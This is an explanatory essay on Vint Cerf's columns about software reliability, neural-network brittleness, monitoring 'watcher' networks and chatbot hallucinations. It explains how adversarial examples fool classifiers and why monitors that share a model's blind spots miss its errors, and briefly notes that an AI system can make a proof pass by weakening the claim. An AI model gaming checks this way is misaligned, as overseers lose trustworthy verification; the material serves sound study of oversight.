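# Vint Cerf's Communications of the ACM columns on machine learning and AI

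## The column and the programmer's duty to write reliable software, 2014 to 2019

Vinton G. Cerf (born 1943) is an American computer scientist who designed TCP/IP with Robert Kahn. TCP/IP is the set of rules that computers on different networks use to exchange data, and the Internet runs on it. Cerf and Kahn received the 2004 Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Cerf joined Google in 2005 as a vice president and Chief Internet Evangelist. From 2012 to 2014 he was also president of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists and programmers. According to CircleID's *Vinton Cerf Retires After Two Decades at Google* (2026), news of his retirement from Google came on 30 June 2026, and it was to take effect the following week.

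As ACM president, Cerf wrote a column called "From the President" in Communications of the ACM, the society's magazine. When his term ended, the editor-in-chief, Moshe Vardi, invited him to keep writing, and the column became "Cerf's Up". The columns are short opinion pieces for computing professionals, on subjects ranging from digital archives to the pandemic. Cerf reports no experiments in them and cites little. His first subject was unreliable software, and he returned to it when he began writing about AI.

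Readers of the later columns need to know a little about two kinds of AI program. Numerical weights determine what a neural network does, and a training procedure finds those weights from examples, so nobody writes the rules by hand. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. Chatbots are built on LLMs. In 2014 none of this had much to do with how people produced software, and the first column is about ordinary programs that people write line by line.

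### Assertions, proofs and counterexamples

In *Responsible Programming* (July 2014), Cerf wrote that people who write software "should have a clear sense of responsibility for its reliable ..." and for its resistance to compromise and error. This definition is modest because it asks for an attitude. Cerf conceded straight away that nobody seems to know how to write software without bugs, but he wanted to explore how far a conscientious programmer could get anyway.

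The column grew out of a conversation with Cerf's friend Steve Crocker, who had pursued a dissertation on proving programs correct. Cerf had himself published a piece called "A View of Verification Technology" in 1981. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what a precise written specification requires. Such a proof covers every input, including those that nobody thought to test. A related technique, model checking, systematically explores the states that a model of a system can reach, looking for bad ones. Its inventors won the 2007 Turing Award.

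Few programmers proved anything about their programs, which Cerf blamed partly on tools with interfaces "only a mother could love". He also thought that proofs were hard for anything beyond the simplest program, and that even working out the conditions that define correctness was a challenge. He rightly did not blame the halting problem. Alan Turing showed that no single procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops. People can still prove that one particular program stops, or that a program meant to run for ever, such as an email client, stays within well-defined states.

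Cerf's proposal was an interactive tool that would test assertions while the programmer was still writing the code. An assertion is a statement about a program's behaviour that a tool can check. Suppose a programmer wants the total of an array *a* of *n* whole numbers, stored at positions 0 to *n* − 1, and writes a loop that adds *a*[*i*] to a running total for *i* = 0, 1, 2 and so on, up to and including *n*. Each access to the array needs the assertion 0 ≤ *i* < *n*. The tool searches for values that break it and soon finds some: when *n* = 3 the loop reaches *i* = 3, and 3 < 3 is false. That is a counterexample. The program would read whatever lies in memory past the end of the array. (If it wrote there instead, the result would be a buffer overflow, a classic way into other people's computers.)

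The programmer changes the loop so that it stops as soon as *i* reaches *n*. Now the tool can prove the assertion for every *n*, because *i* starts at 0 and only grows, and the loop reads the array only while *i* < *n*.

This proof does not show that the loop computes the right total, because a loop that visits every position and adds nothing to the total would satisfy the assertion too. To rule that out, the programmer must also assert that the final total equals *a*[0] + … + *a*[*n* − 1]. The corrected loop may fail this second assertion if the total is a signed 32-bit number, which cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. An array containing that number and a 1 would then give the wrong answer. The tool would report this error only if the programmer had written the second assertion.

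Cerf suspected that it may be even harder to show that a program does nothing undesired. Taken literally, this is too strong, because tools routinely prove that a program avoids a specific undesired behavior, such as a loop reading past the end of an array. But the possible undesired behaviors are endless, and a proof covers only the ones someone has specified.

Cerf was willing to settle for less than proof. If the tool could not prove an assertion, it might at least search for a counterexample and fail to find one. That result is useful but much weaker, since checking all arrays of up to ten elements does not show that the assertion holds for an array of eleven. He also saw that libraries, the ready-made code that most programs use, could help or hinder the tool. A library that the tool cannot inspect may hide bugs. But if a library came with assertions that its routines always satisfy,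 the tool could rely on them without examining the routines again.

The closest tool Cerf knew of was a programming environment by the designer Bret Victor, which shows the results of running a program while the programmer edits it. He guessed that closer work existed and invited better-informed readers to write in. One example was Dafny, a language from Microsoft Research, which already came with an editor that checked assertions in the background as the programmer typed. Cerf's more important observation, and the one that drew a reply, was his impression that professionals did not regularly use such tools.

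### Larus's case for legal liability

James Larus, a computer scientist in Lausanne, agreed in a letter to the magazine that hardly anyone outside research used defect-finding tools. But the tools had already improved over decades of research, and he thought another improvement was unlikely to change what companies did. "The answer is legal, not technical," he wrote. He wanted lawmakers to prohibit the standard software licence, in which the maker disclaims all liability, and to hold software to the same terms as any other manufactured product. If a program was insecure or did not work, its maker would have to show that it had built the program with sufficient care. Larus expected the financial pressure to change companies' behaviour, which exhortation had failed to do.

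A letter from Dennis de Champeaux of San Jose appeared alongside the one from Larus. It was part of a separate argument about whether computing is a branch of mathematics and did not address Cerf, but it bears on the same question. De Champeaux described software development as trial and error followed by endless patching, and asked for research on formal techniques for every phase, from requirements to running system. He allowed that most software products do not need formal verification, but gave Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL security library that came to light in 2014, as one example of what happens without it. The flaw was a missing length check, which let a server read past the end of a piece of data and send a stranger whatever it found there. An assertion like the one in the summing loop would have exposed the error.

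Larus seems to have had the better explanation of why programmers neglected the tools, because when good tools go unused for years, their quality is probably not the only obstacle. But liability would have done little for a firm whose only option was a proof system its staff could not operate. Liability and better tools therefore depend on each other, and Cerf moved some way towards saying so. UMGC's *Internet Evangelist Sheds Light on Winning the Losing Battle for Cyber Security* (2016) reports a talk that year in which he still addressed programmers directly, telling them to "shoulder the burden" for the quality of what they write. Two years later Cerf (2019), in *The Battle for a Safer Internet*, a keynote at the University of Colorado's law school, called for "a certain amount of liability" for harmful or irresponsible behaviour. He compared it with seatbelt laws and smoking bans, but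 those penalise drivers and smokers, whereas Larus wanted to penalise the equivalent of the carmaker. In the same speech Cerf returned to his tool, now picturing it as a small piece of software that sat on his shoulder and told him that line 123 contained a buffer overflow.

Europe is about to try something close to Larus's remedy. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the new Product Liability Directive, applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Member states have until 9 December to write it into national law, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. In Germany, Nicolas (2026) warned readers of an Apple news site in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the new rules will cover makers of apps and AI systems.

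The Directive contains two of Larus's demands almost as he made them. Its definition of "product" includes software, and no contract can limit or exclude a manufacturer's liability to an injured person, so the standard disclaimer has no effect for the harms that the Directive covers. The Directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied without a commercial purpose.

On care, the Directive is stricter than Larus was. He would have let a manufacturer off if it could show that it had built the software carefully, and under the Directive carefulness is no defence. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it. "Defective" means that the product lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Proving this about someone else's source code would often be hopeless, so there are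 several aids:

- A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and presumes a defect if it does not.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.
- Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

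The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions. It cannot avoid liability by arguing that the flaw arose after the sale if the cause was an update under its control or its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

The European Union's law covers far fewer harms than Larus had in mind. It compensates only natural persons, so a company whose systems go down has no claim. It covers death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not exclusively for professional use, and the loss or corruption of non-professional data, but not damage to the defective product itself. A program that, in Larus's phrase, "simply does not work" therefore gives its buyer no claim unless it also causes one of the covered harms. The law also excludes purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) illustrates this with JPMorgan, which leaves the customer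 to bear an AI agent's losses. Under this law, a firm that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries without proof of fault, but not for the lost money.

Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers insecurity as such. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of digital products, including software, have had to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, and a full notification within 72 hours, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). This reporting duty does not provide compensation.

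One of the Directive's defences bears on Larus's original complaint about neglected tools. A manufacturer avoids liability if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow the defect to be discovered. What the firm itself knew presumably doesn't matter. If a checker would have found the bug, a company that never ran one should not be able to rely on this defence. It is unclear whether courts will read it that way, or whether the pressure will change how companies build software, because the first claims can concern only products that are not yet on sale.

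### Leaving hard problems to AI

In *AI Is Not an Excuse!* (October 2019), Cerf objected to a new reason for programmers to put off work. He had heard people say that AI would eventually solve some difficult problem, so there was no point in working on it now, and he replied, "Sorry, wrong answer." He had been making a similar case in talks. *Vint Cerf on AI, at ORNL* (Sill, 2019) quotes the abstract of a talk in which Cerf called AI and machine learning, along with blockchain, part of an "overhyped mantra".

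The column is more favourable to AI than its title suggests. Cerf praised DeepMind's game-playing systems, speech recognition, translation and the reading of medical images. He also credited machine learning with cutting power use in Google's data centres by 40%, but that figure refers to the energy used for cooling, and the reduction in total consumption was much smaller. He contrasted these successes with the brittleness of neural networks, which can fail in ways that nobody predicts.

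His main argument, which did not depend on brittleness, was that machine learning does not address much of what makes software unreliable. Analysing a program for mistakes, he wrote, "requires tools I would not identify with traditional AI or ML". A safe update requires a device to confirm where the new software came from and that nobody altered it on the way, so engineers need to think carefully about authentication. He thought security in general was not solely a matter for AI, but he made an exception for fraud detection, where card companies already used models to flag unusual spending.

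Cerf did see a place for AI in hard problems. In February of the same year, *Libraries Considered Hazardous* proposed using it to help deal with truth and falsehood online. Cerf argued that no person or group could curate the Internet's contents, and that the job would take widespread collaboration, partly with automated tools based on AI and machine learning. He imagined digital libraries whose contents adjust as new knowledge arrives. He was not confident that it would work ("We can but try"). Unlike in the October column, people would share the work with machines from the start instead of waiting for them.

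### What AI has changed

Cerf's remark about bug analysis is now the most outdated of his remarks. By late 2026 AI agents built on LLMs find exploitable flaws in widely used software and write the repairs. They have ported programs of hundreds of thousands of lines from one programming language to another in days or months. They also write long proofs, some of them of research-level mathematics, in formal languages that let a computer check every step. An agent that hunts for bugs still typically runs conventional tools such as compilers, tests and checkers as it works, so software analysis and AI are no longer separate in practice.

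The same is true of the 2014 claim that proofs are difficult for all but the simplest programs. The 2019 issue of Communications of the ACM that carried *AI Is Not an Excuse!* indicates the limits of verification at the time. Its contents page, *How ACM Evolves in Response to Community Needs*, lists a paper on CertiKOS, a verified operating-system kernel, as evidence that formal verification could scale to a "moderate-size program", in this case 6,500 lines of C. A major reason verification was so rare is that specialists had to construct such proofs largely by hand, and AI can now do much of that work.

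This also matters for liability in Europe, where a manufacturer will struggle to persuade a court that a flaw was undiscoverable if a widely available model can find it in an afternoon.

Other parts of the 2019 column have held up. Devices still decide whether to accept an update by checking a digital signature, which doesn't require a trained model. Updates matter more if bugs are inevitable, which may be why Cerf relaxed his standard slightly in a 2021 talk. Bizz Buzz's *Software should be bug free to check cyber threats* (2021) reports him saying that software's creators have an ethical duty to make it bug-free, or at least to know how to fix it after distribution. His advice against waiting for AI was also sound, even though the people he was arguing with turned out to be partly right about AI. A company that stopped looking for bugs in 2019 because it expected AI to find them later would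 have shipped unsafe software for years. The AI systems that write formal proofs today also depend on proof checkers that people spent decades building without AI.

Cerf also mentioned, almost in passing, the difficulty of conceiving the right conditions. AI has had its most striking successes where somebody had already supplied the specification. A mathematical theorem usually has a short statement on which experts agree. When an agent ports a program to another language, it can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the results. This works well, and porting to Rust can also remove a whole class of bugs because the language's rules exclude most memory errors. But a faithful port will still apply the wrong tax rate if the old program did.

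De Champeaux's letter illustrates how specifications go wrong. He complained that nobody had shown him a proof, however informal, that sorting returns a permutation of its input, meaning the same items, possibly in a different order. If a specification requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that ignores its input and returns a row of zeros meets it. Requiring a permutation as well rules that program out. De Champeaux also described a sorting routine in the Cygwin library whose running time was guaranteed to grow with the square of the input's length on certain inputs. Such a routine can satisfy both requirements and still bring a large system to a halt, so whoever writes the specification also has to think of limiting the running time.

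An AI system can suggest missing requirements like these, but it can also make a proof succeed by weakening the claim. For example, if it adds a condition to the summing loop that the array is empty, the loop never reads the array and the assertion about *i* holds trivially. A proof checker will accept this proof because it is valid. Someone has to compare the specification with the program's purpose to catch the problem.

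## Neural networks that fail without warning, 2018 to 2022

The tool that Cerf imagined in 2014 works only if a programmer can specify what the program should do. Nobody can specify, in terms of pixels, what a photograph of a dog is. Programmers instead train a neural network on labelled photographs, its training set, but then they have no specification to prove anything against. They have to test the network to see where it fails.

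In early 2018 Cerf was optimistic about testing. In *A comprehensive self-driving car test* (Cerf, 2018), he asked whether self-driving cars should have to pass a driving test, and concluded that those of Waymo, which he disclosed is a sister company of Google, already pass a harder one. He reported that Waymo had tested its cars over four million miles on city streets, 2.5 billion miles in simulation and more than 20,000 simulated scenarios. Waymo's staff created unusual situations by having people jump out of portable toilets at the roadside and by throwing stacks of paper in front of the sensors. The cars also carry back-up brakes, steering and computers, and aim for a "minimal risk condition" if a hazard develops.

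These figures measure Waymo's testing effort. The column gives no crash rate, and four million miles is far too few to establish one for fatal crashes, since American drivers cover very roughly 100 million miles per road death. Simulation adds miles, but only in situations that somebody has recorded, staged or thought to vary.

Five months later Cerf was more worried. His next column on the subject, *On Neural Networks*, appeared in July 2018 (volume 61, issue 7, according to researchr's *Communications of the ACM* listing). In it he called himself "only a layman" and began with successes, mostly from his employer, Google, and its sister companies. DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten the Go champions Lee Sedol and Ke Jie. Cerf also cited Google's data-centre saving, which in 2018 he still correctly described as a cut in the cost of cooling. He praised networks that recognise diabetic eye disease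 and cancerous cells.

Hermann Kaindl of Vienna corrected one of Cerf's examples in a letter to Communications of the ACM. Cerf had written that AlphaGo Zero learned chess well enough in 24 hours to beat most computer players, and maybe all of them. Kaindl replied that the program was AlphaZero, and that it combines its neural network with a search, written by hand by its programmers, that looks ahead through possible moves. He had tested the network from LCZero, a public reimplementation, without the search against Merlin, a program of his that tied for sixth place in the 1989 computer chess championship. Merlin won decisively because the network often blundered when tactics mattered. Cerf conceded both points and blamed "a deadline effect".

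Networks have since become much better at chess without search, but Kaindl's point applies beyond chess. Search can catch a network's blunders because the rules of the game let a program work out exactly what can follow a move. Nobody can do that for a cancer diagnosis or a loan, so something else has to catch the errors.

Cerf warned that training sets may be biased in ways their makers don't know about, that a small change in the input can produce an extreme change in the output, and that people may come to depend too much on neural networks or let them act without human intervention. He called such systems "brittle", meaning that they work well on most inputs but fail badly and unpredictably on others. He recommended attention to the training sets and "assiduous testing against a wide range of inputs".

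### Why tiny changes can fool a network

Cerf used what he called a "cartoon model" to explain why neural networks are sensitive to small changes in an image. Each pixel is one dimension, so an image of 10,000 pixels is a point in a space of 10,000 dimensions. Hyperplanes, which are flat boundaries like a line across a page, separate images of dogs from images of cats. If the pixels change a little, an image of a dog may end up on the cat side.

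Small changes to pixels can be enough to fool a classifier because an image has so many of them. Suppose a classifier multiplies the brightness of each pixel (0 for black, 1 for white) by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and outputs "dog" if the total is positive and "cat" if it is negative. Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and a certain photograph of a dog scores +0.8. An attacker who knows the weights darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. Few people would notice the change, which is less than three of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Each pixel lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, but 10,000 of them together lower it by 1.0, to −0.2, and the classifier outputs "cat". An image altered in this way is an adversarial example.

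Random changes of the same size barely affect the score. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.01 at the toss of a coin, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.01 (0.0001 times the square root of 10,000). This limits what Cerf's remedy can achieve, because someone who tests the classifier on noisy photographs, even for years, will practically never find the combination of changes that breaks it. The tester has to calculate that combination, as an attacker would.

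Cerf called the effect chaotic, but in this simplified example the score changes in proportion to the shift. The example also differs from a real network, whose decision boundaries are curved in the space of pixels. They are flat only at the last layer, which separates images by features that earlier layers have computed. Close to any one image, though, many networks behave enough like the simple classifier for the same arithmetic to work.

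### Generative adversarial networks are something else

Cerf introduced adversarial examples under the wrong name, generative adversarial networks (GANs). He wrote that in a GAN one network tries to fool another into taking a dog for a cat. A GAN's two networks are a generator, which turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator, which receives a mixture of these fakes and real training images and has to tell which are real. They train against each other until the fakes become convincing. The discriminator's task isn't to tell dogs from cats, and the purpose is usually to obtain a good generator. Making an adversarial example requires only a trained classifier and a calculation like the one above, not a second network.

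The confusion continued in 2019, when Cerf described machine learning as "failing dramatically (see Generative Adversarial Networks)" in the abstract of his talk at Oak Ridge. When Sill posted the abstract to a mailing list, another member asked which dramatic failure Cerf meant, and Sill didn't know. In 2022 Cerf again went straight from GANs to altered road signs and car markings that defeat recognition. Ian Goodfellow co-wrote early papers on both subjects, which probably made them easier to mix up.

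In 2022, Cerf made the sound suggestion that attempts to fool a network can also improve it. The standard defence, adversarial training, does this without a GAN. During training, a program repeatedly calculates adversarial examples against the current version of the network and trains the network to label them correctly.

The defence works only partly. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust image classifiers with ordinary ones. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the most robust model classified 78.80% of unaltered images correctly. It still got 62.12% right under a standard set of attacks that could shift each pixel by up to 4/255 of its range. An ordinary classifier gets almost none right under such attacks, so robustness has improved since 2018. But a barely visible change still turns a right answer into a wrong one for about one image in six. The robust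 model is also less accurate on unaltered images than the best ordinary model, which reaches 91%. Accuracy is higher on CIFAR-10, which has only ten categories, at 93.6% without an attack and 75.28% under one, even though the permitted shift is twice as large. The newest model on the leaderboard that Bunzel used dates from 2024, so these figures leave out any later progress.

A robust classifier may also label images differently from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used a GAN to do roughly what Cerf had imagined. They took four robust ImageNet classifiers, two at a time, and searched the GAN's possible images for ones that the two labelled differently, for example one as a lion and the other as a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels for 1,008 images, with ten judgements per image. The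 classifiers' labels matched individual people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, which is no better than chance.

That result is weak evidence against the models, because the two classifiers always chose opposite labels and each person had to side with one of them, which made an average of about 50% inevitable. It does show that none of the four clearly agreed with people more than the others did. Seventeen other robust models, which were not used to make the images, give a fairer comparison. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

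### Watcher networks

In *Quis Custodiet Ipsos Custodes?* (October 2022), Cerf asked how anyone could tell that a neural network's decision was wrong. The title is Juvenal's question, "Who will watch the watchers?" His examples were mistakes by self-driving cars, attacks on friendly forces, wrong cancer diagnoses and unfair decisions about loans and parole. He wondered whether engineers could build "watcher networks", separate neural networks that would learn from the feedback of human or artificial observers and signal when another network had probably made a wrong decision. He offered this as speculation and gave no design.

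How accurate such a watcher must be depends on what the network is used for. Suppose a network makes 10,000 decisions, 100 of them wrong, and the watcher catches 90% of the errors but also flags 2% of the correct decisions. It would raise 90 correct alarms and 198 false ones, so fewer than a third of its 288 alarms would be right. That would be excellent for loans, because staff would check 288 applications instead of 10,000 and only ten errors would get through, but it would be intolerable for a car that brakes at every alarm.

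Now suppose the watcher shares half of the first network's blind spots. It cannot detect 50 of the errors, and it catches 90% of the other 50.

| | Separate blind spots | Half the blind spots shared |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 90 | 45 |
| Errors missed | 10 | 55 |
| False alarms | 198 | 198 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 31% | 19% |

The staff check nearly as much as before, but more than five times as many errors get past them. A monitor is therefore much less useful if it fails on the same inputs as the network it monitors.

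### Asking the network how sure it is

Colleagues at Google told Cerf about a simpler approach called uncertainty estimation, in which a network estimates how likely its output is to be correct. A classifier normally converts its scores into probabilities that add up to 1, such as 0.95 for dog and 0.05 for cat, and the largest serves as its confidence. The operator accepts decisions with confidence above some threshold and sends the rest to a person.

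This crude method is hard to beat. According to *ShiftGuard* (2026), large comparisons on image classifiers have repeatedly found that simple confidence scores hold up well against more elaborate ones, provided the classifiers are well trained. *probly* (2026) includes a benchmark in which ImageNet classifiers could decline to answer on some images. Evidential methods, which train a network to estimate its own uncertainty, consistently did worse than the baseline. Among the methods that beat it, how the ensemble (the group of networks whose answers are combined) was built seemed to matter more than the mathematics for representing uncertainty.

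A network's confidence becomes less reliable when its inputs stop resembling the training set, which is when an operator most needs it. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) tested this on artificial data and on cancer images from a different hospital system than the training images. As the data shifted further, declining the low-confidence cases removed fewer of the errors, and the classifiers became "over-confidently wrong". Temperature scaling, a common fix, divides all of a network's scores by the same number so that its stated confidence better matches its accuracy. It improved that match in the tests, but it barely changes which cases rank as most doubtful, so a person would still receive the wrong ones. Ensembles of separately trained networks improved the ranking.

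*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) explained part of the weakness. One network in the study reduces every image to 768 numbers before it picks a category. Its confidence is a single number computed from these, so small changes to the 768 numbers affect confidence in only one direction and leave it almost unchanged in the other 767. An image can therefore become less like the dogs in the training set while the network stays just as confident that it shows a dog.

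Shin and Kim's detector, CANARY, looks for signs of error that the confidence score misses. It takes the part of the 768 numbers that contributes least to telling categories apart and measures its distance from the same part for training images that the network correctly put in the same category. CANARY is close to Cerf's watcher, although it has no network of its own. Shin and Kim combined it with the confidence score and tested it in 385 settings where the images differed from the training data. The combination ranked errors at least as well as confidence alone in 382 of them. The improvement was only 0.42 and 0.08 of a percentage point for two versions of the same network, and it was largest where confidence alone was a poor guide.

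### Do the watcher and the network make the same mistakes?

Recent measurements suggest that it is realistic to assume half the blind spots are shared. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared pairs of probes, which are simple classifiers that read an answer from a model's internal activity. The two probes disagreed on only 39% or 43% of the more accurate probe's mistakes, depending on the type of probe. On the rest, both were wrong, and a watcher that relied on disagreement would have raised no alarm. Using probes from different model families did little to reduce these joint failures.

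A different model catches more of a model's errors than a second call to the same model does. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) tested models on pointing to things in images. A second call to GPT-6.1 repeated 83% of its errors, while a different model made the same error in 39% of cases. The figures were 64% and 29% for Sonnet 5.5, and 73% and 48% for Gemini 3.8. Disagreement with the second call flagged 4 of GPT-6.1's 23 errors, while disagreement with the other model flagged 14. The sample is small, but all three models show the same pattern. An operator gains little by paying for the same model to check its own work.

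Better models may make this harder. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 LLMs. In one dataset of 71 models answering 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. The more accurate the two models were, the more their wrong answers coincided, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues also had some models grade others, as a watcher would. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked shared mistakes as correct. The models in this study are now old, so the 60% figure may no longer hold.

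A vote among several watchers may not solve this problem. In a letter to Communications of the ACM, apparently one of those published under the heading *Neighborhood Watch* (2023), a reader told Cerf that Philip K. Dick had already described his problem in "The Minority Report". In Dick's story, three people who can see the future predict crimes, and the police make an arrest if two of them agree. A police chief accused of a future murder looks for the dissenting report. He discovers that the two reports against him both predict the murder, but describe different futures and give different reasons for it, so there was no real majority.

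If three watchers make independent errors and each is right 90% of the time, their majority will be right 97.2% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tried a vote among 15 models on legal questions, and the majority was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model managed 90.5%. The models' errors were not independent, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Giving weak models as much say as strong ones can't be the main reason the vote did worse, because 15 independent models that were each right only 80% of the time would reach more than 99%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote gave no way to identify which one.

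Cerf also allowed for human observers, and the evidence for them is more encouraging. *LAION-C* (2025) measured how often people and vision models fail on the same images, on a scale from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (always). The values were between 0.15 and 0.45, so a person should notice many errors that a second network would miss.

People also fail when the image doesn't contain the answer. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained five types of network on photographs of skin lesions and found that all five misclassified the same images far more often than chance would produce. They showed 190 of these images to six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, along with 80 that every network had classified correctly. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the doctors' agreement with the recorded diagnosis was 0.61 for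 the images the networks had classified correctly and 0.08 for those they had misclassified. Some of the images were blurred. Neither doctors nor networks can do much with a blurred photograph, so the patient needs a sharper one or a biopsy.

A watcher can also fail because of biased training data. Cerf wrote in 2022 that the training sets for loan and parole decisions contain flawed human decisions. Suppose loan officers used to turn down reliable applicants from one district. The records label these applicants "refuse", so a network that refuses them will be scored as correct on any test that uses the same records. Its confidence will probably be high as well, because the pattern is consistent, and a watcher trained on those records will not flag the refusals. Repayment data cannot reveal the error, since the refused applicants had no loans to repay. The lender would have to grant loans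 to a small random sample of the applicants the network would refuse, and see how many repay.

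## Chatbots that state falsehoods, 2023 to early 2025

A network that decides on loans can err only by choosing the wrong label, but a chatbot writes whole paragraphs, and any sentence in them may be false. A false statement that a language model presents as fact is called a hallucination. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by February 2023 Cerf had asked it about himself.

Cerf described ChatGPT's biography of him at an investors' conference in Mountain View on 13 February 2023. It "got a bunch of things wrong", according to SiliconANGLE's *‘Salad shooter’* (2023). Prakash (2023), in *‘Father of the internet’ Vint Cerf tells investors to think*, adds that he asked for an emoji at the end of a sentence and got an apology instead. Cerf told the investors not to back chatbots just because the topic was hot. He thought the best use for the technology at the time was writing fiction,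 and when someone asked for a better one, he said "Snake oil". He said that poor advice can have medical consequences, whereas a poor short story harms nobody.

John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, spoke at the same event and was more hopeful. He too complained that ChatGPT was "confident even when it's wrong", but he expected useful business applications within a year or two. He also thought AI might exceed human intelligence 10 to 20 years sooner than the 40 to 50 years people were then predicting. Both men had an interest in the matter, since Google had introduced its own chatbot, Bard, less than a week earlier, and the launch had gone badly. Hennessy's forecast has held up much better than Cerf's remark about fiction. They also disagreed about the cause of the errors. Hennessy suggested training models on a more carefully chosen part of the web, but Cerf held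 that a chatbot could get things wrong even if it had learned only from true statements.

### The obituary test

In his column *Large Language Models*, in the August 2023 issue of Communications of the ACM, Cerf described giving a publicly available chatbot the prompt "Write a 700-word obituary for Vint Cerf" and getting back many "invented but false statements about my life and work". In Fast Company's *Internet pioneer Vint Cerf*, an interview from the spring of 2023, he said that the obituary credited him with other people's work and credited other people with his. In a June 2024 lecture, reported in BetaKit's *Vint Cerf’s internet history lesson at University of Waterloo*, he added that the chatbot had invented family members.

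Some of the errors follow from the prompt. An obituary normally gives a date of death, and any date would have been false because Cerf was alive, so a false date would show little about the chatbot's reliability. (Newspapers also write obituaries of living people, but they leave the date blank.) The invented relatives are stronger evidence. Obituaries usually list survivors, so the chatbot had a reason to name some, but it could have named Cerf's real family. The misplaced credit is the best evidence in the test because nothing in the prompt explains it.

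Other people's tests also differ in whether the question assumed something false. Nugent (2025), in *Who Does Google AI Think You Are?*, recalls asking an early ChatGPT about Leeds winning a televised five-a-side football tournament in the 1970s. ChatGPT gave the date, score and goalscorers of a match that never took place. The journalist Tony Polanco, in *WTF?! ChatGPT says that I'm dead*, asked only "Who is Tony Polanco?", and the answer described him as dead. When he asked how he had died, ChatGPT gave a date in September 2021 and an age of 38, although he was 41 at the time.

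Cerf's test is an anecdote about one chatbot, and he did not count the errors. Its strength is that he could judge every sentence, which people can rarely do when they use a chatbot to learn something. The column also improved on his February remarks by giving readers a prompt they could try with their own names.

### How a language model produces a falsehood

Cerf's favourite way to explain these falsehoods was to compare a chatbot to a salad shooter, a kitchen gadget that chops vegetables and drops the pieces into a bowl. In the Fast Company interview he said that training chops factual sentences into little phrases called tokens, and that the chatbot then puts the pieces together "in a grammatically credible way". He contrasted chatbots with web search, which ranks existing pages, partly by how many other pages link to them. A search engine leaves each page whole, so the reader can see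 who wrote it, but chopping up and recombining text destroys the connection between the text and its author.

He was right about the lost connection, but the rest of his description is misleading because the model does not store tokens cut from documents. During training, a program repeatedly hides the next token of a real text and adjusts the model's weights to make the correct token more probable. The finished model reads the whole preceding text, as Neon Vagabond's *Explaining LLMs to laypeople* describes. It then calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The preceding text includes the user's prompt and everything the model has produced so far, up to a length limit.

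This explains why chatbots get so much right. After "The World Wide Web was invented by", a good model gives "Tim" a high probability and "Vint" a very low one, although both men's names often appear near the word "Internet". A machine that combined fragments haphazardly could not do that. The model uses context to assign these probabilities, although Cerf (2025), in an essay written that January, blamed some hallucinations on training that "does not fully take into account the contexts" of tokens. The training objective, however, does not distinguish a true continuation from a false one that is equally likely to follow the text.

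Suppose a man has two children, and the training data hardly mentions them. After the words "He is survived by his wife and", the model gives "two" a probability of 50%, "three" 30% and other continuations 20%. If the program picks at random according to these probabilities, it will write "three" 30% of the time. Obituaries that mention three children usually name all three, so the model then produces a third name that suits the family's country and the children's likely age. Its probabilities may be spread thinly over dozens of names, but the reader sees only the one the program picked. Uncertainty estimation tries to use this kind of spread as a signal.

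A longer text is more likely to contain an error. A 700-word obituary might contain 50 checkable facts. If each has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that all 50 are right is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so nearly two obituaries in three would contain at least one error. For nine obituaries in ten to be completely right, the error rate per fact would have to fall to about 0.2%.

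Theory supports Cerf against Hennessy on training data. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) considers facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A model can learn spelling from millions of examples, but it can't work out Cerf's birthday from other people's. The paper covers models that have been through only the first stage of training and are calibrated, meaning their probabilities match the real frequencies. Such a model will produce false facts of this kind at a rate at least close to the share of them that appear only once in the training data. If that share is 20%, at least about 20% of the birthdays it produces will be wrong, even if every sentence in the data is true. Selecting better web pages would stop a model from repeating myths, but it would not solve this problem.

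### Why guessing pays

A model can produce the tokens for "I don't know" instead of a birthday, and later stages of training can make that answer more likely. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argued that developers have had little reason to train models this way because most of the tests on which they compete give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

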